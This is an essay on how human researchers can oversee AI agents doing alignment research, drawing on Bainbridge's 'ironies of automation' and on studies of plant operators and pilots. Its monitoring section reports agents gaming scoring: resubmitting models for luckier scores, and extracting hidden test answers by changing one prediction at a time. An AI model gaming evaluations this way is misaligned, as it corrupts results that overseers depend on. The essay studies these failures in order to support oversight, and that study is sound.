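# Ironies of Automation: Alignment Researchers Left to Monitor AI Research and Take Over

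## Alignment research done by AI agents, and the human role that remains

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used the term "ironies of automation" for a problem she saw in process plants. Engineers automate a job because people do it slowly or unreliably, then leave a person to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill that the person used to get from doing the job every day, but the machine now does that work. The same arrangement is spreading through research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. AI agents run a growing share of the experiments, while human researchers set the goals, read the results and decide whether to believe them.

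In 2026 David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, had to judge an AI agent's research on a question they had studied themselves. With several co-authors, they had spent months on the personas of language models (the characters a model can take on) and on how far a developer can control them. Their paper was not yet public. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the same question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, rented processors and access to the open web, and it produced a finished paper. Africa and Voudouris graded the paper as referees at a leading conference would and gave it 2 out of 6, a rejection. Africa wrote that "the experiments and methodological choices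 were bizarre, and hard to understand".

The faults were mostly errors of judgement. The agent had written its code, repaired its computing setup and run its experiments with almost no help. But it had planned about 42 hours of open exploration and settled on a method after five. It seemed to have hand-picked the character traits it tested, and one of its measures looked circular. AI reviewing tools had flagged much of this beforehand, but they also raised so many minor complaints that the agent gave them all similar weight, while Africa and Voudouris could tell which faults were fatal to the paper.

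Kirgis and colleagues chose Africa and Voudouris as judges because they had worked through the same question themselves. The experiment cannot show that this background was necessary, because the two knew that an AI had written the paper, they had their own preferred approach, and the paper was bad enough that a less prepared referee might also have rejected it. It does give an example of well-prepared reviewers, whose preparation came from doing the research.

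### What the agents do, and why laboratories want them to

A research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out research steps, such as writing code and running experiments, with limited human input. Automated alignment research is research by such agents on making AI systems behave as intended. Alignment here concerns what a system aims at, not how clever or morally good it is. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives the example that an AI running a huge phishing campaign for a ruthless scammer is aligned with its user.

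Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe a typical project in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They picked ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), and assigned five agents at a time to each. Each agent read a shared literature survey, proposed and wrote up a way of training a small model, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and submitted it for scoring. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

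Laboratories want AI agents to do alignment research because human researchers are few and slow. According to Transformer, about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and roughly six times as many did by 2025. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, fears that AI systems will greatly speed up the building of more capable AI while the work of making it safe still waits on people. Anthropic, in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), likewise wants automation to let safety research "keep pace". Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, would hand well-specified problems to agents so that researchers can spend more time on the vaguer ones that most need human judgement. Agents are also cheaper. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour,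 while an agent cost them about $4.

### What monitoring means when the work is research

A researcher who monitors agents mostly reads, whereas a plant operator watches instruments. In Chen and colleagues' project, each method came with a short paper that the agent had written before seeing any results, a copy of the code, a score on each benchmark (a standard test), and a pass or fail on whether the trained model had kept its general abilities.

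The agents produced 1,601 such methods, far more than a person could check by rerunning them. Chen and colleagues therefore used automated checkers, tools (often other AI models) that look for errors before a person does or instead of one. One checker read the code for banned shortcuts, such as training on test data. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected any method whose description left out something important. After the runs, a further check of the agents' logs for cheating confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In most of them the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score, and none became a method that Chen and colleagues reported. The percentage excludes any cases the checkers missed, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying very hard to hide cheating.

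Wen and colleagues' agents used tricks that none of the researchers had predicted. The agents could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked, but they could not see the correct answers. Some changed the prediction for a single test question, resubmitted, and checked whether the score went up, which gave them the answer. No rule prohibited this. A person monitoring research therefore has to notice when a number looks wrong, even if the cause is not on any list of known problems.

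In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an honesty test on today's model reveals about a stronger model in real use. They expect agents' remaining mistakes to be where reviewers do not look, because developers train agents on human approval, which discourages only the mistakes that reviewers catch. This prediction rests on argument rather than measurement, but the training pressure it describes seems plausible.

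OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its staff still choose what to work on, pick which findings to follow up, and make the final decision on whether to scale up, halt or release a system. It is less clear how much people help by suggesting approaches. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from ideas by experienced human researchers and 30 without, and the two groups did about equally well. Wen and colleagues had earlier found, with an older model, that agents improved faster and reached higher final scores when each was assigned a different starting direction. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people were still pivotal in designing new benchmarks, especially at the ideas stage. The better model used by Chen and colleagues may explain part of the disagreement. In both their project and Wen's, though, people had already chosen what to score, and Chen and colleagues would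 leave that choice to people.

Bowkis and colleagues expect the human role to shrink further. In their sketch of a later stage, the agents propose the research programmes and draft most of the safety assessments, and the human researcher resembles a funding body that reads the reports on its grants. Carlsmith uses the term "hand-off" for a stage beyond that, where people no longer play any meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good. Short of hand-off, he describes people evaluating the work as it appears and intervening only when they see a problem, which is the kind of monitoring job Bainbridge wrote about.

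### Three forms of takeover

Takeover means a person resuming work that a machine was doing, as when a pilot takes the controls back from an autopilot. In research, takeover has three forms, which require different abilities.

The lightest intervention is rejecting a result, as Africa and Voudouris did. The reviewer has to find the flaw in a finished piece of work and judge whether it is fatal, but in principle doesn't need to be able to produce better work.

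Redoing the work by hand takes more effort, because someone has to rerun the analysis, rewrite the code or try the idea in another setting. Wen and colleagues did something close to this with one of their agents' best ideas. The original task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the idea had recovered 0.78 of the gap between the weaker model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning older methods by hand, and the best of these had recovered 0.23. When the team tried the agents' idea on a larger model with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to tell from noise. They suspect their own implementation as much as the idea, and only someone who knows the production system in detail could tell which was at fault. This kind of work is still needed because, according to TechRadar's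 *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, jobs that look finished can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction.

A person can also take over by stopping a line of work. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the second agent had to detect when a certain kind of model's input data had drifted from what the model has learned. It gave up its initial hypotheses one after another, committed to a negative result, and went through ten rounds of review and revision without changing course, receiving a weak rejection each time. Kirgis and colleagues deliberately stayed out of the research, so nobody knows whether a researcher who was following along could have rescued it. But to stop work at the right moment, a person has to know where it is heading before the paper is finished.

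### Four problems that look alike

The worry that AI will make researchers "lose their skills" covers at least four problems, only one of which is the loss of a skill.

Skill decay is the loss of a skill through lack of use. Someone who has found their way around a city from memory for years might buy a satnav and, ten years later, be unable to find the hospital without it. Similarly, after a long time reading agents' summaries, a researcher might lose the ability to notice that test data have leaked into training data.

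Researchers may also never develop some skills in the first place, just as someone who has only driven automatic cars hasn't learned to use a clutch. A newcomer who starts out with agents and never debugs a training run alone may look just as competent as an older colleague for as long as the agents do well.

Situation awareness, which means knowing the current state of the work and where it is heading, can be lost in an afternoon, even when skill remains. An excellent driver who is woken in the middle of roadworks after two hours asleep in the passenger seat still knows how to drive, but can't choose a lane until they have worked out where the car is.

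Automation bias is accepting a machine's output, or missing what it fails to flag, because the machine is usually right. For example, a writer types "form" instead of "from" in a letter. The spell checker doesn't underline it because both are words, so the writer sends the letter without looking again. The writer can spell both words and would have caught the mistake on a typewriter.

Researchers who monitor AI agents may be unprepared to take over for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Practice can restore a skill that has decayed. A skill that never formed has to be taught, starting with easy cases and with someone to correct mistakes. A researcher who has lost track of the work needs time and a good account of its current state, or better, a share in the work throughout. A researcher who checks only what an automated tool flags needs a reason to look elsewhere, which more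 skills training won't provide.

A remedy for one problem can also worsen another. A clear summary of an agent's last three days will help a reviewer who has lost track of its work. But if the agent wrote the summary, it increases automation bias, because the reviewer is more likely to accept the agent's version of events.

These problems also require different tests. To detect skill decay, an experimenter has to measure the same people before and after a period of working with the machine, with the machine off both times. That comparison doesn't work for newcomers, who score low to begin with, so the experimenter has to compare them with newcomers who learned without the machine. To test situation awareness, the experimenter has to interrupt people in the middle of a task and ask what is going on. Automation bias shows only while the machine is on and wrong. An experimenter who runs just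 one of these tests may attribute a poor score to the wrong problem.

Africa and Voudouris probably had none of these four problems when they rejected the agent's paper. They had recently done the work by hand, knew the question from working on it, and had no reason to assume that the agent was right. Their rejection is therefore weak evidence of how well reviewers would judge such a paper after several years of mostly reading.

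There is more evidence from other occupations. Plant operators, airline pilots, reactor operators, endoscopists (doctors who examine the gut with a camera) and programmers have all worked beside machines that took over part of their job. Four questions make their cases comparable with one another and with the alignment researcher's:

- What remains for the person to do?
- Which ability suffers?
- How did anyone measure that?
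- What did people try as a remedy, and did it work?

The question about measurement deserves the most suspicion, because a lower simulator score, less success at the real job and a worker's own feeling of being out of practice are different kinds of evidence and may disagree. A remedy should count as working only if people caught more failures or handled them better afterwards, not because they attended the training.

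## Process-plant operators: Bainbridge's argument of 1983

A process plant makes a product such as a chemical, a fuel or electricity, and has to keep its temperatures, pressures and flows close to their targets. By the early 1980s, automatic controllers did much of this work. A controller might measure the temperature in a vessel and adjust a steam valve to bring it closer to the target, and a large plant had many controllers running at once. The operators sat in a control room in front of panels of readings. In some plants, the controllers ran normal production and shutdown, while the operators started the plant up and dealt with anything abnormal.

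Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, asked whether people could still do their part of that job. She worked at University College London and had studied process operators since the late 1960s. Her paper came four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which operators' mistakes played a part. Barry Strauch, a retired investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, recalls in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) that managers, designers and regulators responded by calling for human operators to be removed from such systems altogether. Bainbridge thought this could not work and that trying it would leave the remaining people with a harder job.

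### What automation leaves for the operator

An engineer who thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient will try to remove them from the system. Bainbridge saw two ironies in this. First, designers also make mistakes, and these can be a major source of trouble in a running plant. Second, the operator is still left with every task the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator do them.

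The operator then has to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, call someone more experienced or take over. Taking over requires the manual skill to bring the plant back to a steady state and the ability to work out what has failed.

Studies that Edwards and Lees collected in 1974 showed that experienced operators move a unit's output to a new level smoothly and quickly, with very few actions. With an inexperienced operator, the output swings above and below the target. Something similar happens with a shower in which the hot water takes several seconds to arrive. The owner turns the tap to the right place and waits, while a guest keeps turning it because nothing seems to happen, then finds the water too hot and turns it too far the other way.

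Bainbridge wrote that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the judgement of how far to move a control and when. A formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore be inexperienced. Such an operator has to adjust a control, wait for the effect and correct it, and the corrections add to the workload. If the readings start to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was a misjudgement. A person usually takes over because something is already wrong, so the situation may call for unusual actions. The operator ought then to be more skilled than average and have less to do.

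Diagnosis depends on a different kind of skill, because an operator facing an unfamiliar fault has to invent a strategy from what they know about how the plant behaves. Bainbridge argued that people can retrieve this knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. As evidence, she asked readers to think of any subject they had passed an exam in at school and had not thought about since. She also argued that people develop this knowledge only by using it and finding out whether it worked. Trainees who learn the theory in a classroom, without suitable practical exercises, will probably not understand much of it, and will not remember much because they have never had to recall it during the task.

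The second claim leads to the warning that matters most for who will be able to take over in future. In 1983 the people who monitored automatic plants were mostly former manual operators, who had learned how a plant behaves by controlling one. Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which nobody could expect later generations of operators to have. A plant might therefore run safely for years after automation because its staff had learned the job through manual control. Managers could not infer from those years that later operators would monitor and take over equally well.

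The first generation of operators risks losing its skills, and the second risks failing to develop them. Africa and Voudouris had worked on the AI agent's question themselves, so they are in the position of Bainbridge's former manual operators.

An operator also needs what Bainbridge called working storage and researchers now call situation awareness. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Rather than memorising readings, they were building up predictions and decisions, for example that a tank would fill within 20 minutes and that someone would have to cut the flow before then. An operator who has to take over quickly from an automatic system has little time to do this, and acts on minimal information until they have had a chance to check and think.

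### Why monitoring is no easier

Bainbridge argued that these difficulties remain even if the operator only has to watch and call the supervisor when something looks wrong, because the supervisor will not be able to take over without practice either. She also doubted that the operator could do the watching.

She cited Norman Mackworth for this. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Mackworth began studying in 1943 why British air force operators were missing German submarines on their airborne radars. He had people watch a clock hand, which stood in for a radar display, and report its rare irregular movements. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after half an hour and then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

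Bainbridge put the finding more strongly. She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens, and concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible". The fall of about a tenth in Mackworth's clock experiment is much smaller than her claim would suggest. But his watchers knew that irregular movements would come, whereas a serious fault in a well-run plant might come once in a career, and one miss could cause a disaster. Her conclusion may be right for plants, but the clock experiment does not establish it.

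Psychologists have also disagreed about what declines. Watchers may miss more signals because they have become worse at telling signals from noise, or because they have become more reluctant to report anything when unsure. Signal detection theory separates the two by looking at false alarms as well as correct detections. *Beyond detection rate* points out that the detection rate alone conceals the difference. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, describes a review by Swets, one of the theory's developers, who found more than ten studies in which watchers became more cautious with no loss of sensitivity. Other studies, five of them with the same kind of clock test, did find a loss. In a control room, an alarm helps an operator who has not seen a reading drift, but one who saw the drift and decided that it was probably nothing may need an easier way to raise a doubt.

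Bainbridge thought plants needed an automatic alarm with a sound for basic monitoring, because people do it badly. But somebody still has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators don't monitor a system well once it has worked acceptably for a long time. This is close to what researchers now call automation bias. Plants had traditionally tried to keep operators attentive by making them write a log, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

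Bainbridge's last objection to monitoring is that even an attentive operator may be unable to tell whether the automatic system is working properly. A plant installs the system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The operator has to know what correct behaviour would be, which is already hard in a batch process whose readings are supposed to follow a particular path over time. When a computer makes the decisions, it can also work faster than a person, weigh more factors and apply more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. A person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since it is unclear what that person should judge by if the engineers brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate.

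The argument is convincing for checking decisions one at a time. It is weaker where the results are easy to see, since an operator who could never calculate the best settings can still notice that a vessel is overheating. But that check comes late and depends on an obvious sign of failure, which is absent in the hard-to-supervise alignment research tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

She also considered how the job affects operators. At one plant she knew of, operators working at night would run the process by hand unless a manager was there to stop them. Skilled operators know they can take over if necessary. For operators without that confidence, the job is boring and carries great responsibility, yet gives them no chance to acquire the skills that responsibility requires. Operators also lose status, and may insist on high pay as the last sign of a standing that the work no longer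 justifies.

### The remedies and what each requires

Bainbridge summed up the problem as a paradox in which automation gives the operator a task that only someone in direct control of the process could do. She did not think one solution would suit every plant, and she attached conditions to nearly all her suggestions.

Operators need alarms wherever they must notice an unlikely event quickly, and Bainbridge was willing to have "alarms on alarms". In a plant with many control loops, a person cannot get to the right part in time without them. But a mass of flashing red lights confuses people, so the plant also needs some analysis of which alarms matter. Screens that show the target value next to the actual one do not solve the monitoring problem, because an operator who expects the computer to work will not watch them. Operators used to computer displays may also be lost when an emergency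 takes the displays away, so she liked a proposal to wire the main readings directly to the panel and leave only the finer quantities to software.

Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. A good controller can hide a developing fault by correcting for it. If a tank has a slow leak, the controller keeps the level steady by gradually opening the inlet valve, until the valve is fully open and the level suddenly drops. She wanted the automatic system to monitor for unusual control movements like this as well as for readings outside their limits. People tend to get worse gradually when a task overwhelms them, and lists of human strengths included this as an advantage over machines. Bainbridge did not want engineers to copy it, because gradual deterioration in a machine is hard to detect.

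If a person has to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must make them using methods and criteria, and at a pace, that the person can follow. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees cannot retrace the steps to find where the disagreement starts. This requirement may rule out the most technically efficient method, even though efficiency was a reason for installing the computer.

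One popular idea for keeping people alert was to give them more to detect. Bainbridge warned against doing this by making the computer fail more often, because the operator would then stop trusting it. She mentioned a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work. She objected to making the computer less reliable in the working plant, but not to showing people rare faults on a simulator.

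Bainbridge argues that what should happen after a failure depends mainly on how fast it develops and whether the plant can simply stop.

| Situation | Who should respond | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown is simple and cheap | The automatic system, by shutting down | Stopping must itself be safe, which rules out an aircraft in the air |
| The process can run for several minutes without attention | The operator, after working out what is happening | The operator has those minutes |
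| The failure is faster, but still leaves time for a drilled response | The operator, from practised habit | Frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and enough understanding to cover every category of failure |
| The response takes more actions than one person has time for | The automatic system for some, a highly practised operator for the rest | The same practice as above |
| The failure develops within seconds and without warning | The automatic system | It must be reliable, whatever that costs |

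For the last case, she added that if engineers cannot make the automatic response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. This is the only place in the paper where she recommends against having the plant, and it shows how little she trusted a person to rescue a fast process. She gave a pressurised-water reactor as an example of a system that can fail this fast. Knowing the plant's current state would not help the operator, because nothing changes beforehand to warn them.

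Bainbridge's first choice for keeping up manual skill was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. If managers found this laughable, she said, they had to provide simulators. A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but people can learn fast and accurate reactions only on a realistic one. For fault-finding, simple pictures of the control panel are enough if the fault shows in a steady reading and the operator has time to wait for the readings to settle. If the fault shows as a change over time, the operator needs a simulator whose readings change.

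Operators who can recognise known faults may not be able to deal with unknown ones, and no trainer can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge proposed teaching operators general strategies through problems they can solve from what is already known about the plant. She did not think written procedures could replace this training, because they never cover every possibility and operators have to fill the gaps. She wrote that it is ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

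Operators get plenty of practice when alarms go off all day, but little when they rarely have to step in. The most successful automatic systems may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training, but few companies would spend the most on operators they hardly ever use.

The last part of the paper covers systems in which the computer assists a person who keeps doing the job. Bainbridge favoured these systems but found the same difficulty in them. An operator who follows a computer's advice reacts more slowly than one who can work out the next step alone, and gets no practice in thinking. She wondered whether a very good display might teach an operator less about the plant, since people remember what they have had to think about. She also noted that the operator must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or the two will fail as a human team does when its members have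 not agreed who is responsible for what.

### How much evidence she had

Bainbridge's argument takes up five journal pages, including references, and its parts are unevenly supported. The studies by Edwards and Lees show what skill looks like by comparing experienced with inexperienced operators, but she cited nobody who had tested the same operators before and after a long period of monitoring to see whether skill fades. For her claim that unused knowledge is hard to retrieve, she appealed to the reader's memory of school. Her account of how operators develop a feel for the plant drew on her own 1975 research. She reported the warning about later generations as "some concern", without saying whose, and it would have been difficult to test while former manual operators still worked in the control rooms. Her argument about the impossible task rests on reasoning that readers can check for themselves.

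Other experiments of the time had mixed results. Wickens and Kessel, whom Strauch cites, found that people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automatic one. Ephrath and Young, whom Bainbridge did cite, found that manual control gave better results with a single loop, but an autopilot gave better results in a busier cockpit simulator. Bainbridge concluded that automatic help is most useful when people have a lot to do.

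Bainbridge's remedies were careful proposals, with less evidence behind them than her diagnosis. She cited research on how to train people to find faults, but she named no plant where hands-on periods, simulators or better alarms had helped operators handle real failures better.

### What later reviewers found unresolved

Read and Waterson (2023) counted 2,826 citations of Bainbridge's paper on Google Scholar in *Automation, artificial intelligence and robotics*, their editorial for an anniversary issue of the journal *Ergonomics*. The citations show that people found the argument useful, not that anyone tested it, and the reviews that come closest to a test mostly draw on accidents.

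Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation … still going strong at 30?*, reviewed cases from three fields that depend heavily on technology. They concluded that the technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies were "still there". They acknowledged that a review of published cases makes it hard to say how widespread the problems are.

Strauch had helped to investigate several of the accidents he wrote about, including one aboard the cruise ship Crown Princess. The captain and his deputy switched on an automatic navigation system, entered the wrong sea state, and then widened the steering limits to silence the alarms that followed. They handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. The ship's turns grew larger, and the mate, who did not know about the settings, switched to manual steering and caused increasingly severe swings. The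 ship heeled 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people on board were injured before the captain and his deputy ran back and steadied the ship.

Strauch regards this as almost exactly what Bainbridge predicted, and the swings do resemble her description of how an inexperienced operator controls a process. But the accident does not show that the mate had lost a skill. He had taken over a ship without knowing what state it was in, and the investigators blamed the captains' settings and poor training in the navigation system. Of the four problems distinguished earlier, this is mainly poor situation awareness, and to a lesser extent skills that were never learned.

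His case of a ruptured oil pipeline is closer to what she wrote about supervisors and simulators. In 2010 a line broke near Marshall, Michigan, and spilled more than 800,000 gallons of oil. Alarms sounded almost at once in the control centre in Edmonton, Canada, but for more than 17 hours the operators took them for signs of a harmless gap in the flow. They started the pumps twice to close the supposed gap, which pushed more oil through the break. The supervisors they called in made the same mistake. The operators had trained on simulators, but the training had become routine and had not prepared them for this.

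Alarms were not a dependable remedy either. Operators who hear many false alarms sometimes switch the alarms off, which according to Strauch led to a 1987 train accident that killed 16 people.

These cases can't show how often monitoring goes well, because successful takeovers are rarely investigated. Strauch reports that accidents in aviation, chemical refining and nuclear power became less frequent as automation spread. In 1983, two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States. By 2017, the country's last fatal commercial jet accident had been four years earlier. Strauch credits better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. Automation can evidently make a system safer overall while making the person in charge less able to take over when it fails, and Bainbridge's argument is about the second effect.

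Strauch still considered the ironies unresolved, partly for financial reasons. Training costs money and brings in no revenue, so companies seldom provide more than regulators require. He knew of no agreed standard for how much of the time people should run an automatic system by hand. He also thought researchers had yet to find procedures that let operators get the full benefit of automation while keeping their vigilance and skills.

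Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object to an assumption that engineers tend to make and that Bainbridge left implicit, namely that a machine can replace a person in one part of a job without changing the rest. They call this the substitution principle and argue that it holds only where the parts don't affect each other, which they nearly always do. They mention an operating theatre in which staff received a new system for monitoring patients on heart bypass. To see rapid changes in blood pressure, the staff had to go through an elaborate set-up routine before each operation, and they came to call the resulting display the "normal" screen.

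They also apply her irony to her own remedies. Training and procedures usually aim to make people behave uniformly, but in an unexpected situation the plant depends on operators' ability to depart from those procedures. Designers end up imagining a worker who is "compliant for the most part but creative when necessary". This agrees with Bainbridge's remark about teaching operators to follow instructions, and adds a reason to be careful about the kind of training a company offers. The paper is an argument with examples and contains no new measurements.

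The fullest review of these problems in artificial intelligence is *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) by Endsley, a specialist in situation awareness. She finds that loss of skill, loss of awareness and heavier mental work at critical moments all also occur with AI. She also describes new difficulties that affect Bainbridge's remedy of having machines make decisions in a way that a person can follow. Systems that learn from data have no distinct rules to trace, and often even their developers do not know which features of a situation drive the output. The systems also change over time, so what people learn from experience goes out of date, and they need retraining after each change. Fluent answers in ordinary language leave out cues, such as the source of a claim, that readers would use to judge how far to trust it.

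Endsley also doubts that people will notice when they have lost track. In her meta-analysis of 37 studies, people's ratings of their own situation awareness had very little relation to their scores on objective measures. An operator who does not feel lost will not ask for more time. Her first irony, that AI is still not very intelligent, described the chatbots of early 2023 and is now the most dated. The other ironies would get worse as systems improve. In her review's section on training, she notes that researchers had done relatively little work on how AI affects the development and upkeep of skills.

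Reviewers have also made the claim stronger. Bainbridge wrote that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial "may be" the operator's contribution. Endsley states a general rule, which she calls the automation conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to know what is going on and be able to take over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which applies the argument to AI agents, likewise claims that skills and awareness fall as a system does more, but describes the evidence for agents as "emerging". The stronger version is easier to test because it predicts that operators' awareness and ability to take over decline steadily as the machine performs more of the task. Testing it requires measuring how people perform with the machine switched off, which accident reports cannot do. More people have been measured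 this way in airlines and nuclear plants than in the process industries for which Bainbridge wrote.

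## Airline pilots: which skills fade, and what advice to hand-fly achieved

Several machines in an airliner's cockpit each take over part of the flying. The autopilot moves the controls and the autothrottle sets the engine power. The flight director works out what the controls should do and shows it as two bars on the pilot's main display, so a pilot flying by hand need only keep the bars crossed in the centre. The flight management computer holds the whole route, tracks the aircraft along it and changes course at each point. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, estimates that pilots use automation for 90 per cent of flying time, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General.

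Pilots can switch off a cockpit's automated systems one at a time, so researchers can grade how pilots perform without them. Bainbridge had no such test for the plant operators she wrote about.

### Hand skills and thinking skills in a 747 simulator

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged 17,844 flight hours. The study built on a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. Those pilots could still scan the instruments and move the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at the mental tasks of recalling the steps of a procedure, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising that something was abnormal.

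Airline pilots are a different case because they never stop flying. They can turn the automation off now and then for practice, and airlines expect them to follow what it does, for example by making their own estimate of where the descent should begin. Casner and colleagues expected hand skills to last regardless, but thinking skills to last only in pilots who actually followed along.

Each pilot flew a NASA simulator into an airport that most of them had never used. A co-pilot working for the experimenters carried out routine requests but never pointed out a mistake. Roughly every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilot whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something else.

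Casner and colleagues tested hand skills under three conditions. In one, the pilot used the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director. In another, the pilot flew by hand but kept the flight director and autothrottle. In the third, the pilot flew from the basic instruments alone, which pilots call flying on raw data. They counted an error when the pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or when the course needle reached the edge of its scale.

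Pilots made few errors in the arrival and the approach. Pilots on raw data left their course once in 48 assignments during the arrival, and the differences between conditions were not statistically significant in either phase. Pilots did worse in the missed approach, when a pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away. They missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other. It is unclear which condition was worse, because Casner and colleagues attribute the 12 misses to pilots without the flight director in their table but to pilots with it in their text. Overall, Casner and colleagues judged the pilots' hand skills rusty but largely intact, although only 2 of the 16 pilots ever practised with everything switched off.

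The pilots did worse on the mental tasks. They had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight management computer. All 16 had learned to do this in training, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and 15 flew to it, so nearly all still knew how to work the equipment. But four never started a descent that they had read from the chart and spoken aloud. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three went below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

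Casner and colleagues then made instruments fail, having secretly turned off the system that would normally have warned the crew.

| What failed | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Consequence | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 strayed from their altitude | 13 |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 15 | 10 | 6 strayed from their heading | 9 |
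| Every airspeed reading was wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, and their main difficulty came after that. All five who did not check another altimeter left their assigned altitude, though a correct reading was available in the cockpit. Pilots who said they sometimes practised such failures in their airline's training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures.

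Mind-wandering was also linked to errors in the thinking parts of flying, but not significantly to errors in hand control. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time with full automation and 6.9 per cent of the time when flying on raw data. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and got more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed. Mind-wandering accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in navigation errors between pilots.

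These results fit the idea that thinking skills fade without use, but they don't measure the fading. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and inferred a loss because nearly all of them had once trained in the skill. The sample was a small group of volunteers, and a pilot whose mind wanders may always have been a weaker navigator. The two kinds of test also have no common scale, so navigating by beacon may just be harder than holding a speed. The 1971 experiment helps because it tested people who had been proficient four months earlier and found the same split.

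The skills pilots keep are mainly hand-flying skills, which alignment research hardly uses. A researcher who takes over from an AI agent has to reconstruct what the agent has done and decide what should come next, and well-drilled hand movements help with neither. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a picture of the flight, rely on it and update it, and called this "flat-out intellectual work". The pilots who said the altimeter looked wrong and then kept following it resemble a reviewer who finds a benchmark score suspicious but never recomputes it another way. The comparison has limits, since the pilots' charts contained the right answers and researchers have no such chart. We also can't work out from pilots how fast a researcher's judgement would fade.

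### Recent practice and hand control

Other studies are less reassuring about manual skills. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation and found them below the standard for an airline licence. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's audit, they needed a 4 on a five-point scale and averaged from 3.2 for take-offs down to 2.4 for holding patterns, the loops that aircraft fly while waiting to land. Pilots flying a holding pattern must also keep track of position and timing, so the low score may reflect the same split between manual and mental skills. Young, Fanjoy and Suckow (2006), in *Impact of Glass Cockpit Experience on Manual Flight*, rated 110 experienced pilots and found that those more inclined to use automated modes had weaker manual skills and scanned the instruments less effectively.

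Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, studied what kind of experience protects against this loss. He tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline just after they had passed a licence check. Each flew an approach in cloud, in a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. At the bottom of the approach they could not see the runway and had to climb away.

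Total flying hours were not significantly related to any part of the pilots' performance, but the number of approaches they had flown by hand in the previous month was. Pilots who had flown more of these held a steadier airspeed (a correlation of −0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation) and made smaller corrections at the controls. Pilots with more hours on older, manual aircraft earlier in their careers made smoother control movements but did not fly a more accurate path.

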